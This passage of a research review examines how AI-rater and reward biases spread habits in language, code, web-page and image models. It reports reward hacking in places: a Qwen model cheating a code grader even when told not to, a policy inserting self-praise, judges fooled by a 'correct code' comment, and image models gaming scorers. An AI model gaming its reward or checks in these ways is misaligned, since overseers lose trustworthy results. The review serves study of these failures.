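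These experiments are stronger evidence than OpenAI's account because the researchers controlled what each model learned. They show that training under one prompt can cause a habit under others. But the goblins came from example answers, without a reward or rater. The researchers also used reinforcement learning to train Qwen under one prompt, where it learned to cheat a program that graded its code. It cheated in 42% to 55% of answers under each of the four prompts they tried, including one that forbade cheating. So habits learned from a reward can spread too, although nobody has run this test with a reward for style.

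### Does training on a model's own outputs strengthen a habit?

OpenAI's feedback loop implies that a habit can grow as each model learns from the outputs of the last. *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (Roe, Sanderson and colleagues, 2026) tested this with seven traits, including superstitious optimism, sycophancy and a mystical, effusive tone. The researchers trained a model to show one trait, sampled its answers to requests for advice, trained the next model on those answers, and repeated the process. GPT-4o-mini rated the trait's strength on a scale up to 100. The researchers counted a trait as amplified if, in the fourth round or later, its score was at least 15 points higher than in the first trained model.

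With supervised fine-tuning, in which each round restarted from the original model, traits usually faded or held steady. Given enough data, the mystical tone lasted for 20 rounds without growing. Superstitious optimism did grow in runs that started from 24 example answers, but it faded when the researchers added two more examples. They also ran ten repeats of one run in which it had grown, changing only the random seed after the first model, and it did not grow in any of them. Training on free-form documents amplified a trait in only 12 of 270 runs.

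With preference training, by contrast, optimism and the mystical tone grew over many rounds and in a wide range of settings, sometimes to an extreme. Roe and colleagues used DPO with the newest model's answer as the winner and the original model's answer as the loser, and continued training from the newest model. When each round restarted from the original model instead, the growth mostly disappeared.

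One reason is that the penalty in each training round measured distance from the previous round's model rather than the original, so it didn't limit the total change. If 1% of answers begin with a cheerful line and each round doubles the odds of one, 91% will begin that way after ten rounds. Restarting from the original model stops these doublings from accumulating.

These results suggest that reusing outputs in supervised fine-tuning could preserve the goblin habit but would probably not strengthen it, whereas reusing them in preference data could strengthen it. OpenAI mentions both kinds of reuse but doesn't say how much either contributed, or whether its newer models continue training from older ones. A simpler explanation for the increase in GPT-5.5 is that the reward may still have been in use, since the model began training before OpenAI identified that reward.

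The experiment had no rater, because the newest answer always won. It shows what happens if raters consistently favour a trait, but not whether AI raters would. The datasets were also small, and an AI model scored both the traits and the coherence of the answers. The DPO models still scored as fairly coherent, but their sentences became much shorter, a change that the coherence score largely failed to reflect. One sample from the mystical model reads "You're not broken. You're not failing." and continues in the same manner.

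### "Rather than" in research papers

Zamaraeva and colleagues measured how often language-processing researchers write "rather than". In 4,744 papers from 2019, before chatbots were in common use, the phrase appeared 0.134 times per 1,000 words. In 1,821 papers from January to September 2026, the rate was 0.993, about seven times as high. The phrase appeared eight times in the average 2026 paper and not at all in most 2019 papers.

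The use of contrast in general did not increase as much. "Instead of" fell from 0.165 to 0.105 uses per 1,000 words, and "not only… but" rose only from 0.079 to 0.119. A general shift in how researchers argue would not easily explain this unevenness.

To see whether language models could be the source, Zamaraeva and colleagues gave several models the titles and abstracts of real papers and asked them to write the rest. None of the instructions contained the phrase. The table shows uses per 1,000 words in the first drafts:

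| Writer | Papers with 2019 titles | Papers with 2026 titles |
|---|---|---|
| Original authors | 0.11 | 1.06 |
| GPT-4o | 0.08 | 0.28 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 1.62 | 1.80 |
| GPT-6-sol | 1.98 | 2.24 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.89 | 1.19 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.72 | 1.06 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.75 | 1.03 |
| Tülu 3 8B (open model) | 0.04 | 0.21 |

The GPT models wrote from 200 titles for each year. The figures for Claude and Tülu 3 come from about 45 of those titles, for which the original authors' rates were 0.07 in 2019 and 1.11 in 2026. The 2019 column is the cleaner comparison, because a 2026 abstract may already contain the phrase and lead the model to repeat it.

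GPT-4o, from 2024, used the phrase about as often as the 2019 authors did, while the newer commercial models from both companies used it at least ten times as often. The habit seems to have entered these models after GPT-4o. The 2026 authors used the phrase about as often as the Claude models did. This would be expected if many authors had used such a model, but it isn't proof that they did.

The two main annotators, both members of the study team, labelled 1,000 uses of the phrase as annoying or legitimate without knowing which paper each came from. One found 11.5% of the uses from a general sample of 2026 papers annoying, and the other 8.3%. For 2019 papers, the figures were 1.6% and zero. Because 2026 papers use the phrase so often, the researchers estimate that about half of them contain at least one use that would annoy a given annotator, compared with about 1% of 2019 papers. Both annotators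 expected the 2026 uses to annoy them more, which may have made them more alert to the phrase overall but could not have influenced their labels for particular years.

The uses that annoyed the two annotators tended to praise one option and disparage the other. The annotators also disliked many disavowals, in which the writer declines to make a stronger claim, as in "a hypothesis rather than a tested mechanism". In a separate set that included papers by GPT models, one annotator found 52% of the disavowals and 9% of the other uses annoying, while the second found 21% and 5% annoying.

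Disavowals became more common when models revised their papers in response to an AI reviewer. The first annotator found none of the 31 disavowals sampled from GPT-5.6-sol's first drafts annoying, but was annoyed by 12 of the 36 from its revisions. When the reviewer says a paper claims too much, the model may respond by stating what the paper does not claim. Zamaraeva and colleagues consider this explanation plausible but did not test it.

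### Do raters reward "rather than"?

If preference training caused the habit, the winning answers in preference data should contain the phrase more often than the losing ones. Zamaraeva and colleagues checked this in four public datasets, two labeled by AI raters and two by people. They estimated the factor by which the presence of a phrase multiplied the odds that an answer won, after adjusting for length. A factor of 1 means the phrase made no difference.

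| Dataset | Rater | "rather than" | "not only… but" | "instead of" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | GPT-4 | 0.99 | 1.39 | 0.92 |
| Tülu 3 mixture | GPT-4o | 1.09 | 1.14 | 0.90 |
| HelpSteer2 | People | 1.37 | 1.41 | 1.23 |
| HelpSteer3 | People | 1.24 | 1.13 | 1.31 |

People favoured answers with "rather than" more strongly than the AI raters did. If two answers were otherwise equally good, the one with the phrase would have a 58% chance of winning with people (odds of 1.37) and a 52% chance with the AI raters (odds of 1.09). The formula for the best policy under a KL penalty magnifies this difference. With β at 0.1, training on the human labels would multiply the odds of using the phrase by about 23, while training on the AI labels would multiply them by only 2.4. On these figures, human labels could have produced the habit more easily than AI labels.

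The AI labels also fail to predict which phrases became common. GPT-4 favoured "not only… but" and was indifferent to "rather than", yet "rather than" is the phrase that spread. The decline of "instead of" fits the AI labels but not the human ones. This evidence is all indirect, because the companies' own preference data is private. Raters may also have preferred answers with these phrases for other reasons, such as more careful reasoning, which adjusting for length would not control for.

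A test on minimal pairs avoids some of these problems. Four open reward models scored 424 sentences from research papers, each with its "rather than" clause, without it, and with another clause of the same length in its place. The models scored the original above the shortened sentence in 76% to 89% of cases, and above the version with a replacement clause in 67% to 71%. Much of the gain therefore came from the added length, but some came from the clause itself. Three of the four models also gave extra points to the clauses that one annotator found annoying. All four models belong to one family. Each sentence also had only one replacement, so the result might depend on the clauses' content as well as on the contrast.

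Instructing a model to be honest also makes it use "rather than" more often. UltraFeedback contains 256,000 answers, each written by a model that was given a randomly chosen principle, such as honesty or helpfulness. The odds that an answer contained "rather than" were 15% higher under honesty than under helpfulness, and the odds of "not X but Y" were 34% higher. An instruction to state a confidence level did not have this effect. Because the principles were assigned at random, the instruction caused the difference. But this result comes from prompting models from 2023, so it doesn't show that training a model to be honest has the same effect.

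In the most direct test of preference training, the open model mentioned earlier, Tülu 3, did not use "rather than" more often afterwards. Its developers released a version from each stage of training, and its preference labels come from the mixture in the table's second row. Zamaraeva and colleagues had each version write papers from the same 100 titles and abstracts. They counted 23 uses of the phrase after supervised fine-tuning, 21 after preference training and 26 in the final model, which had also gone through reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers.

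With so few uses, a modest change could have gone unnoticed, though not an increase as large as the one in the commercial models. The AI rater's preference in this mixture was slight, so a stronger preference might still have an effect. But the result does show that preference training on AI labels doesn't always produce the habit. GPT-5.6-sol and the newer Claude models may have learned it from different labels, another stage of training or recent text by other models.

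### The same move in Chinese

Tülu 3 gave a different result for a related phrase in Chinese. In *Not X, but When*, Peng, Jing and colleagues (2026) studied *bushi X, ershi Y* ("not X, but Y"). Chinese readers complain that chatbots use it to reject positions nobody has taken. Five commercial models, including versions of GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek, used the phrase 2.5 to 9.2 times as often as people did in a comparable collection of texts.

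Peng and colleagues then looked at why the models used it. They classed a use as needed if the context gave a reason to consider X and rejecting X told the reader something new. By that standard, 53% of the models' uses were correct but unnecessary, compared with 33% of people's, although the human figure is based on only 33 uses. Claude Sonnet 5.5 labelled the models' uses, and people then reviewed the labels. Two annotators trained in linguistics independently labelled 100 cases and agreed on 77.

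To look for the source, the researchers gave 1,061 Chinese prompts to open models saved at different stages of training. The phrase became more common after supervised fine-tuning in all five model families, and rose again after preference training in Tülu 3 and OLMo 2, the two families with a version from that stage. In Tülu 3, supervised fine-tuning added 0.02 uses per 10,000 characters and preference training added 0.15. Most of the open models still used the phrase less often than people did, so training made it more common without producing a habit like that of the commercial models.

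The preference data doesn't clearly explain this rise. Among about 272,000 pairs in Tülu 3's data, the phrase appeared in 86 winning answers and 75 losing answers, a difference that could easily be chance. The gap in OLMo 2's data was larger, at 253 to 200, but neither dataset showed a clear preference for the phrase after adjustment for length and the share of Chinese text. Preference training may have made the phrase more common indirectly, by making answers longer or more rhetorical.

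Some raters favour the "not X but Y" construction. Peng and colleagues compared the original answers with versions that put the same content in the order "Y, not X". Among pairs with equal quality scores, three of five reward models preferred the original order in 73% to 78% of cases, excluding ties. Claude Sonnet 5.5, used as an AI rater, also compared the originals with versions that simply stated Y. On a scale where 0.5 means no preference, it gave the originals an average of 0.63, both when nothing in the context had suggested X and when the contrast was needed. GPT-6.1-sol had a much weaker preference, at 0.52.

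In one example, a commentary on Lionel Messi's World Cup title said that it meant more than finally winning, though nobody had said otherwise. The AI rater called the sentence "slightly odd logically" but preferred it because it read "smoothly and passionately". The researchers did not ask readers whether they agreed with the rater, so the example shows what the rater rewards but not that people dislike it.

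Peng and colleagues propose an experiment that could settle the cause. Every run would use the same starting model, prompts and amount of training, and only the preference pairs that contain the phrase would change. Repeating the runs with different random seeds would show how much of any difference was due to chance. Such comparisons already exist for planted biases. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes models trained against a reward with a built-in bias towards certain wording. The biased score kept rising while an unbiased one stalled or fell, and the models did worse on tests of the trained task than models trained with a reward without the bias. OpenAI could run the same comparison for goblins, because it knows which reward to remove.

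## Does generated code show the same drift?

AI raters judge code partly by comments, names and padding that have no effect on how it runs. It is much less clear that training on their labels has made generated code worse. Comparisons of generated and human-written code have had conflicting results, and the most relevant training experiments used rewards from tests and automatic code checks rather than AI raters.

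Code is a separate case because a developer can run it. If a function should return the average of a list, a few tests will show whether it does, whatever a rater thinks of the style. Developers can also build preference labels from tests. In *Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization* (2026), for example, the preferred program in each DPO pair passed its tests and the rejected one failed. The term "AI feedback" is also looser in this field. *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025), a survey, applies it to both language models and symbolic verifiers, which check code by fixed rules.

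Tests cover only part of what makes code good. Two programs that pass the same tests can differ in length, naming, comments and structure, all of which matter to whoever has to change the code next. A reward based only on tests ignores these differences. If a developer adds an AI rater to cover them, the rater's preferences become part of the reward. The same happens with prose and with web pages, where the rater may also judge the rendered page.

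### One function, written twice

Developers complain that AI-written code has comments that repeat the code, handles errors that cannot happen, and spreads simple jobs over too many functions and classes. An invented example shows the first two habits. Here is a plain Python function:

```python
def average_price(prices):
    return sum(prices) / len(prices)
```

And here is an over-built version:

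```python
def average_price(prices):
    """Calculate the average price."""
    try:
        # Check whether the list is empty
        if not prices:
            return 0
        # Add up the prices
        total = sum(prices)
        # Divide the total by the number of prices
        return total / len(prices)
    except Exception:
        # Return 0 if anything goes wrong
        return 0
```

For prices of 2, 4 and 9, both versions return 5, so an ordinary test cannot separate them.

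An AI rater reads the text of both. It may favour the second for its documentation and error handling, or mark it down because every comment repeats the line below it. It can't tell whether an empty list could reach this function unless it also has the rest of the program.

A reviewer who works on the program would probably know whether an earlier step already rejects empty lists, which would make the check useless. The reviewer might also spot a bug in the longer version that looks like a precaution. When one price arrives as text, such as "4.50", the plain version stops with an error, while the longer one reports an average price of 0. A test could also catch this, but only if somebody thought to write one with bad data.

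### Can comments and names change a rater's verdict?

Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, tested whether AI judges changed their verdicts on a program after edits that left its behaviour unchanged. For each of five programming languages, they took 200 beginner-level competition problems, with one correct and one incorrect human solution to each, and removed all comments from the code. Six judges then said whether each program was correct, before and after each of six kinds of edit.

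The simplest edit was a comment at the top of the program saying "correct code". The table shows how often four of the judges called Python programs correct with and without it:

| Judge | Correct programs, without comment | With comment | Incorrect programs, without comment | With comment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 84.7% | 92.2% | 36.9% | 49.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 79.7% | 88.1% | 36.5% | 48.2% |
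| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.2% | 82.8% | 19.3% | 34.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 49.0% | 83.3% | 16.5% | 41.9% |

The comment made every judge more lenient towards both correct and incorrect programs, but it didn't always make them less accurate. Llama had been rejecting half of the correct programs, and its overall accuracy rose from 66% to 71%. But even a judge that is only slightly inaccurate can be a poor source of reward, because in training the policy controls whether the comment appears. The Llama policy that Liu and colleagues trained on general requests had already learned a similar exploit, adding text that praised its own answers.

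Comments that described the wrong task had the opposite effect. GPT-4o accepted 60.5% of correct Python programs with such comments, down from 84.7%. This is easier to defend, since a human reviewer would also be suspicious of a program with misleading comments, although the judges were told to assess whether the code was correct.

Another edit replaced every variable name with 24 random letters. Gemini then approved 84.3% of correct Python programs, up from 79.7%, and 48.2% of incorrect ones, up from 36.5%. In further tests, its approval rate rose as the random names got longer, starting from two letters. Moon and colleagues suggest that the judge treats long names as a sign of sophistication. Alternatively, unreadable names may make bugs harder to find, and the judge may approve any code in which it finds none. Testing long, meaningful names would help distinguish the two explanations.

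Padding had a less consistent effect. When Moon and colleagues added one function that the program never called, GPT-4o accepted fewer correct Python programs, while Gemini accepted slightly more. Adding eight such functions made the programs five to six times as long, and Gemini then accepted 89.3% of the correct programs and 53.4% of the incorrect ones. Unused functions are an extreme form of padding, though, and the usual complaint about excess abstraction concerns functions that the program does use.

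Asking Gemini to write test cases before deciding did not solve the problem. The "correct code" comment still raised its approval of correct programs by 8 percentage points and of incorrect ones by 7, and its accuracy on the unedited programs fell from 71.6% to about 67%. If a developer has real tests, running them avoids these errors. The judges in this experiment were models from 2024 and early 2025, and their verdicts on correctness may differ from their preferences between two working programs.

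Some of the instability comes from the judge's instructions. In *Bias in the Loop*, Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard (2026) changed only cues in the prompt. Adding a distraction cut a GPT-based judge's accuracy in comparing generated unit tests from 77.5% to 62.5%. A developer who edits a rater's prompt to discourage one coding habit may therefore change other judgements.

### Do raters and developers want the same code?

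In *Subjective Code Preferences in Experts and Large Language Models*, Mokhova, Dutta and colleagues (2026) asked 73 people with a background in software engineering to compare pairs of Python solutions to the same problem. The 2,944 pairs differed in commenting, modularity, readability or computational complexity. Three experts rated each pair from 0 (strongly prefer the first) to 5 (strongly prefer the second).

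The experts disagreed most about comments. Two experts rating the same pair differed by 1.93 points on average, almost the same as the 1.94 expected from random ratings. In one pair, a model added comments to a short Fibonacci function, including "if n is 1, return 0" above code that plainly did so. One expert strongly preferred this version, and the other two preferred the original. With disagreement this wide, it makes little sense to call a rater's preference about comments wrong in general, though it can be wrong for a particular team.

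The models' preferences were inconsistent. Mokhova and colleagues had them choose between descriptions, such as minimal and extensive commenting, and then between two programs that fitted those descriptions. The two choices matched only 25% of the time for GPT-5 mini and 27% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, so both models usually chose the program that fitted the description they had rejected. A developer therefore can't find out how a rater will label code by asking which style it prefers. The order of the options also affected the choices, and GPT-5 mini kept its choice in 63% of cases when the researchers reversed that order.

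GPT-5 mini sometimes favoured simpler code over more elaborate code. The researchers reviewed 20 pairs on which it had disagreed with at least one expert, and published five. In four of the five, it strongly preferred the simpler-looking program, even when that program was much less efficient. For instance, it preferred a bubble sort, which is slow on long lists, to a merge sort, and it preferred searching through every combination of items to using a faster method. These disagreements were hand-picked, so they don't establish what the model usually prefers, but they show that an AI rater can push towards code that is too simple.

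*Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* (Mittal, Shar and colleagues, 2026) compared the verdicts of 13 AI judges with choices developers made while using coding tools. It used about 500 pairs each of automatic completions, chat answers and edits to existing code. Counting only verdicts that stayed the same when the order of the pair was reversed, the best judge agreed with developers on 68% of completions, 67% of chat answers and 56% of edits.

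To find out why the judges disagreed with developers, the researchers had a language model score each pair on ten criteria per setting, then used regression to estimate how much weight developers and each judge gave each criterion. In chat, the judges gave more weight than developers to explanations of the code. For GPT-5 the difference was 0.355, so a fuller explanation multiplied an answer's odds of winning by a factor about 1.4 times as large with GPT-5 as with developers. This resembles the preference for longer prose that other AI raters have shown.

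For code edits, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 3.1 70B gave less weight than developers to explicit, well-documented code, while Skywork Critic, a model trained as a judge, gave it more. So AI raters' preferences alone don't explain the complaint about redundant comments. Many of these raters seem to favor more explanation around a chat answer but not inside the file.

No judge differed significantly from developers on the criteria specific to error handling and conciseness. The complaint about abstraction has some evidence behind it. Skywork Critic gave extra weight to modular code in both chat and edits. For completions, o3-mini and one reward model gave extra weight to code that handles many kinds of input. In one example of an edit, the developer chose more comments and less error handling, while the judge chose the reverse.

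The results for single judges should be treated with caution. Mittal and colleagues found 35 significant results in 390 comparisons (13 judges on 30 criteria), but about 20 would look significant by chance at the usual 5% level. The results that pool all the judges are more reliable, and they include the preference for longer explanations in chat.

### Is generated code more complicated than human code?

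Several groups have compared human and AI code using cyclomatic complexity, which counts the separate paths through a piece of code. A function with no branches scores 1, and each "if" or exception handler adds 1. The plain function above scores 1 and the over-built one scores 3.

The results conflict. *code_transformed* (2025) found that every model tested wrote more complex Python than people did, but all except one wrote less complex C and C++. In *A Systematic Evaluation of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning Methods* (2025), human code was longer and had an average complexity of 4.50, compared with 3.79 for code from a tuned version of CodeLlama-7B, a small, old model. *Can LLMs Produce Better Object-Oriented Designs than Human-Involved Development?* (2026) describes earlier research with equally mixed results. For example, GPT-4 tended to write more complex Python than people did on 72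 software engineering tasks.

People don't clearly handle exceptions better than models either, although exception handling is one of the main complaints about generated code. *Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code* (2025), a large comparison across languages, found more intricate control flow and more improper exception handling in the human code. *Is LLM-Generated Code More Maintainable & Reliable than Human-Written Code?* (2025) found fewer bugs in the models' Python overall, but on competition-level problems the models sometimes introduced structural faults absent from the human code.

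Some of the conflict probably comes from the human code chosen for comparison. Competition entries are often terse because nobody has to maintain them, while code from an old commercial system may contain years of special cases. The same model-written function can look over-built beside a competition entry and simple beside the commercial code. The fairest comparison would have people and models do the same task in the same codebase.

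The measures also miss much of what developers complain about. Complexity scores ignore comments and count necessary and useless checks equally. The maintainability index, another common measure, combines complexity with length and other features. In Radon, the software that produced the 4.50 and 3.79 above, the index rises with the share of comment lines up to a point, so redundant comments could improve it. These studies therefore can't confirm or rule out a drift towards the habits in the example. They also compare finished models with people, so they would not show which stage of training caused any drift.

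### Labels, tests or training data?

Training on preferences can make code shorter. *Code-Optimise* (2024) built DPO pairs from a model's own solutions, labeled by tests and running times. The best models' solutions became up to 48% shorter at the median on one benchmark and 23% shorter on another. Supervised fine-tuning on such solutions made the code longer, particularly when the examples included slow programs, which tend to be long. Copying can therefore produce bloated code without any preference labels. A model trained on tutorials may also copy their line-by-line comments for beginners.

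Robeyns and Aitchison (2025) ran the experiment that comes closest to answering this question, in *Improving LLM-Generated Code Quality with GRPO*. They trained small models on 200 Python problems with a reward for passing tests and, in some runs, a second reward for code quality. The quality score came from static analysis, which inspects code without running it. The score penalised unused code, complicated functions and overly broad exception handlers, but also missing documentation.

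In 159 blind comparisons of programs from two versions of Qwen 2.5 3B, experts preferred the version trained with the quality reward 78.6% of the time. Its code was also shorter on average. In one example, the model trained without the quality reward imported a library it never used and wrapped its calculation in an exception handler. The other model did neither and checked for an empty list at the start. For OLMo 2 1B, however, the quality reward lowered the share of tests passed from 30.5% to 21.7%. The quality score also falls with the total number of problems found and isn't adjusted for program length, which may partly explain why the code became shorter.

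Tests could also encourage defensive code. Suppose that 2% of training tasks include a hidden test that passes in an empty list and expects 0, and that a program receives a reward of 1 only if it passes every test. If the policy can't distinguish these tasks from the rest, adding a check for empty lists to every program raises its average reward by 0.02 without lowering the reward on other tasks. Robeyns and Aitchison used a KL penalty with a β of only 0.001. At that weight, the optimal policy's odds of including the check would be exp(20), or nearly 500 million, times the reference model's. Real training stops far short of this optimum, but the penalty would barely discourage the check.

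This example is hypothetical, but test rewards can teach unwanted habits. *COBALT* (2026) presents a method for training models to write code over several attempts. Rewarding the share of tests passed was considered first, but preliminary studies suggested that models would learn to keep producing partly correct programs, so the method uses a reward with stages.

None of these training experiments isolates the effect of AI labels, because none used an AI rater's preferences as the reward. A suitable experiment may exist elsewhere in the literature, which is large. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a systematic review of ways to improve generated code, reports 2,718 results from one database before screening. Data for such an experiment is available. Mokhova and colleagues cite CodeUltraFeedback, in which AI judges label code for coding preferences.

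Robeyns and Aitchison's design would need only a few changes. A researcher could sample pairs of programs that pass the same tests, so that the labels cannot reflect a difference in test results, and have an AI rater pick the better program in each pair. One run would use rewards from tests alone, a second would add a reward model trained on the AI labels, and a third would instead add one trained on the same labels, shuffled. A fourth run with developers' labels would show whether any effect is specific to AI labels. Apart from the reward, the runs would need the same controls as the prose experiments proposed earlier.

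The researcher would count comments that repeat the code, functions with only one caller, and exception handlers that can be deleted without changing any test result, including tests with bad data. Counting the same things in the starting model's code would show how much of each habit came from earlier training. If handlers increased equally in all the runs, the tests would be the most likely cause. If they increased only in runs with AI labels, the most likely cause would be the AI rater. Developers would then review the programs without knowing their source and try to add a feature to each, because some excess code causes trouble only when someone has to change it.

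## Do web pages and images become over-styled?

Image generators have clearly drifted towards over-styling. Training against two automatic scorers made their pictures over-saturated or unnaturally dark while the scores kept rising. The evidence on web pages is more favourable. People who compared pages from models trained against AI judges generally liked them, although one model's pages became slightly more alike. Nobody running these experiments traced the purple gradients often associated with AI-made sites to a reward.

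### How does a screenshot become a reward?

Suppose the prompt asks for a bakery's home page. The policy writes the code, a browser renders it, and a program takes a screenshot. A vision-language model, which can take images as well as text, scores the page using the prompt and the screenshot. The developer repeats this several times with the same prompt, and GRPO makes the policy more likely to write pages like those that scored above average.

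Xiao, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Code Aesthetics with Agentic Reward Feedback*, trained two small models, called AesCoder, in this way. The policy wrote eight pages for each prompt, and a rule-based program checked their syntax. GPT-5 then scored a screenshot of the full page out of 100, with 40 points for following the prompt, 30 for aesthetics and readability, and 30 for structure. An agent running on GPT-4o tried up to three buttons or other elements and recorded whether they worked. The reward weighted the screenshot score at 0.8 and the other two checks at 0.1 each.

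GPT-4o wrote the prompts under instructions to describe a site's content and features but not its layout or appearance. This left AesCoder a lot of room to develop a house style, and most of its reward depended on one judge's rating of a single image.

*WebGen-R1* (Jiang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) used a similar reward to train a 7-billion-parameter model of the same name that builds multi-page websites. A site that failed to build received no reward. Otherwise, GPT-4o scored its screenshots from 0 to 5, and the site received another 0.1 if it ran without errors and 0.1 if the model had put its reasoning in the required format. Fixing every error in a site that built therefore added as much reward as raising its screenshot score by 0.1.

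### Why can trivial differences drive training?

GRPO doesn't use these scores directly. It converts each one into an advantage, which determines how strongly training raises or lowers the probability of that output:

advantage = (score − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose three images for one prompt score 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. Their mean is 0.5 and their standard deviation is 0.327, so their advantages are about −1.22, 0 and +1.22. Three other images score 0.701, 0.702 and 0.703, with a mean of 0.702 and a standard deviation of 0.00082, so their advantages are the same. Training pushes just as hard towards the best image in the second group, although it scored only 0.002 higher than the worst.

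*Pref-GRPO* (Wang, Li et al., 2025) calls this an "illusory advantage". It shows that the size of the update is inversely proportional to the group's standard deviation, ignoring the KL penalty and the limits on each update. Under a KL penalty, only the ratio of reward to β matters, so dividing the scores by 0.00082 has roughly the same effect as multiplying β by 0.00082. Some developers add a small constant to the denominator, but a constant of 0.0001 would only reduce the 1.22 in the second group to 1.09.

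Random differences this small would mostly cancel out over many prompts, but a consistent bias would not. Suppose a scorer adds 0.001 to any image with saturated colours, and half the images in each group have them. If the scores otherwise have a standard deviation of 0.1, saturation raises an image's advantage by only 0.01. If that standard deviation is 0.001, saturation raises the advantage by about 0.9. The bias matters most when the scores are otherwise close, so its influence would grow if training made the images more alike.

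### Images that became too saturated or too dark

Wang and colleagues saw both kinds of drift in text-to-image models. These models turn random noise into a picture over a series of steps, and the reward model scores only the finished picture. Training against a reward model called HPSv2 produced over-saturated images. Training against another, UnifiedReward, gradually made the images unnaturally dark while their scores kept rising.

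The two scorers led to different styles, so the direction of the drift depended on the scorer and not just on the training method. An illusory advantage explains why a scorer's slight preference can have a large effect, but not why images become dark instead of bright. For images to darken, the scorer must favour dark images, or something that tends to accompany darkness, at least slightly and fairly consistently.

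AI labels can't be the explanation for HPSv2 (Human Preference Score v2), because its developers trained it on people's choices between images. UnifiedReward's dark style can't be attributed to either kind of label, because people labelled some of its training datasets and other models labelled the rest. The people who labelled images for HPSv2 may have liked richer colours in moderation, or the reward model may have learned the wrong preference from their choices. Testing HPSv2 and a new group of people on the same images at several levels of saturation would help separate these two explanations.

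Wang and colleagues propose Pref-GRPO, which replaces scores with win rates. A preference model compares every pair of images in a group, and each image's reward is the share of its comparisons that it wins. They argue that it is easier to tell which of two similar images is better than to score each one accurately, and that shrinking the advantages would slow the drift without changing its direction. Pref-GRPO greatly reduced reward hacking and raised the overall score on their benchmark of how well images follow prompts by 5.84%, although that benchmark uses Gemini 2.5 Pro as its judge.

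However, win rates don't remove the problem in the formula. In a group of three, an image gets a reward of 1 if it beats both others, 0.5 if it beats one, and 0 if it beats neither. The formula turns these rewards into +1.22, 0 and −1.22, as before. A preference model that always picked the darker image would therefore still train the policy to make dark images.

Win rates can help when the preference model is inconsistent about images of nearly equal quality. It might prefer the first image to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first. Each image would then have a win rate of 0.5, so training would not favor any of them. The improvement Wang and colleagues saw may also have come from a better judge, since switching from scores to comparisons meant changing the reward model too.

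### Did people check the trained pages?

A judge can agree well with people before training and still be exploited, as happened with the policies that learned to refuse writing tasks. It is more useful to check whether the judge and people still agree about the pages the trained model produces.

Two other projects trained models on web design and asked people about the results. *UI2Code^N* (Yang, Hong and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to write code that reproduces a page from its screenshot. *Learning Design Taste through Verifiable Synthetic Environments and Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Choubey, Saxena and colleagues, 2026) trained one to repair and build landing pages. The table shows what each of the four projects checked.

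| Trained model | Agreement between judge or reward and people | Pages used for that check | People's verdict on the trained model's pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| AesCoder | Same choice in 80.9% of comparisons | Ten other models' pages | About even with GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 |
| WebGen-R1 | Correlation of 0.762 | 101 sites, model not named | No separate comparison |
| UI2Code^N | Correlation of 0.65 | Its own, after training | Beat GPT-5 in 56% of comparisons and lost in 28% |
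| Landing-page model | Gap of 0.045 between gains in reward and with experts | Its own, after training | Beat its starting model in 60% of comparisons |

For AesCoder, ten people and GPT-5 compared 200 pairs of web pages. The people agreed with each other 68.7% of the time, and GPT-5 agreed with them more often than that. GPT-5's ranking of ten models also closely matched the ranking on Design Arena, a site where visitors vote on web designs. But both comparisons used pages from models that Xiao and colleagues had not trained against GPT-5.

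GPT-5 wrote some of the pages used for supervised fine-tuning, chose between its own pages and those of another model, supplied most of the reward, and judged the final benchmark. On that benchmark, reinforcement learning raised the 4-billion-parameter AesCoder from 78.1 to 81.9, above GPT-5's score of 81.0.

People then compared AesCoder's pages with those of four other models on 100 prompts. AesCoder won nearly half the time against GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, and more than 55% of the time against two open models with about 30 billion parameters. This makes it unlikely that AesCoder had learned to make pages that GPT-5 rates highly but people dislike. But GPT-5 had scored AesCoder more than 12 points above one of those open models, so people may have seen a smaller difference than GPT-5 did. People also never compared AesCoder with the version from before reinforcement learning, so their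 judgments can't show whether reinforcement learning made its pages better or more heavily styled.

WebGen-R1's results show that a visual score is not a good guide to whether a website works. Its average visual score of 3.94 out of 5 was the highest of the 16 models tested, just above Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 3.90, but its sites passed only 29% of the functional tests, compared with 58% for Claude's. Training did not sacrifice function for appearance, since the starting model had passed less than 2% of those tests. GPT-4o was the judge in both training and evaluation.

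To check the reward, Jiang and colleagues had three experienced front-end developers rate 101 sites for function and appearance. Their ratings had a correlation of 0.762 with the judge's scores. How to interpret this depends on which model built the sites, but the paper describes them only as generated from the benchmark. If many were broken, the correlation could be high because the developers and the judge agreed on those, even if they didn't agree on the rest. Suppose 30% of the sites are blank and get 0 from both the developers and the judge, while the other sites average 3.5 from each, with a standard deviation of 1. The overall correlation would be about 0.79 even if the two sets of scores for the working sites were unrelated.

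If the trained model built the sites, the result is better evidence. About 96% of its sites rendered, and with only 4% blank, the same calculation gives a correlation of 0.33. Most of the agreement would then have to come from the working sites. Publishing the correlation for working sites alone, separately for the starting and trained models, would show how strong the agreement is on those sites.

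### A test for reward hacking

UI2Code^N has much less room to develop a style of its own because its task is to copy a given page. If the target has a plain white background, a gradient makes the copy worse. During training, a judge compared the policy's attempts with the target and with each other, and each attempt's reward depended on how many others it beat. Yang and colleagues used no KL penalty. Fine-tuning the judge had raised its agreement with people from 62% to 94% on 100 held-out samples.

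They also tested for one kind of reward hacking. A model can match a screenshot by fixing every element at exact coordinates, but the page may then break on a screen of another size. The share of elements positioned this way was 0.7% before reinforcement learning and 0.5% after. This rules out one shortcut, but the test measured only how elements were positioned, not whether the pages had become more decorated.

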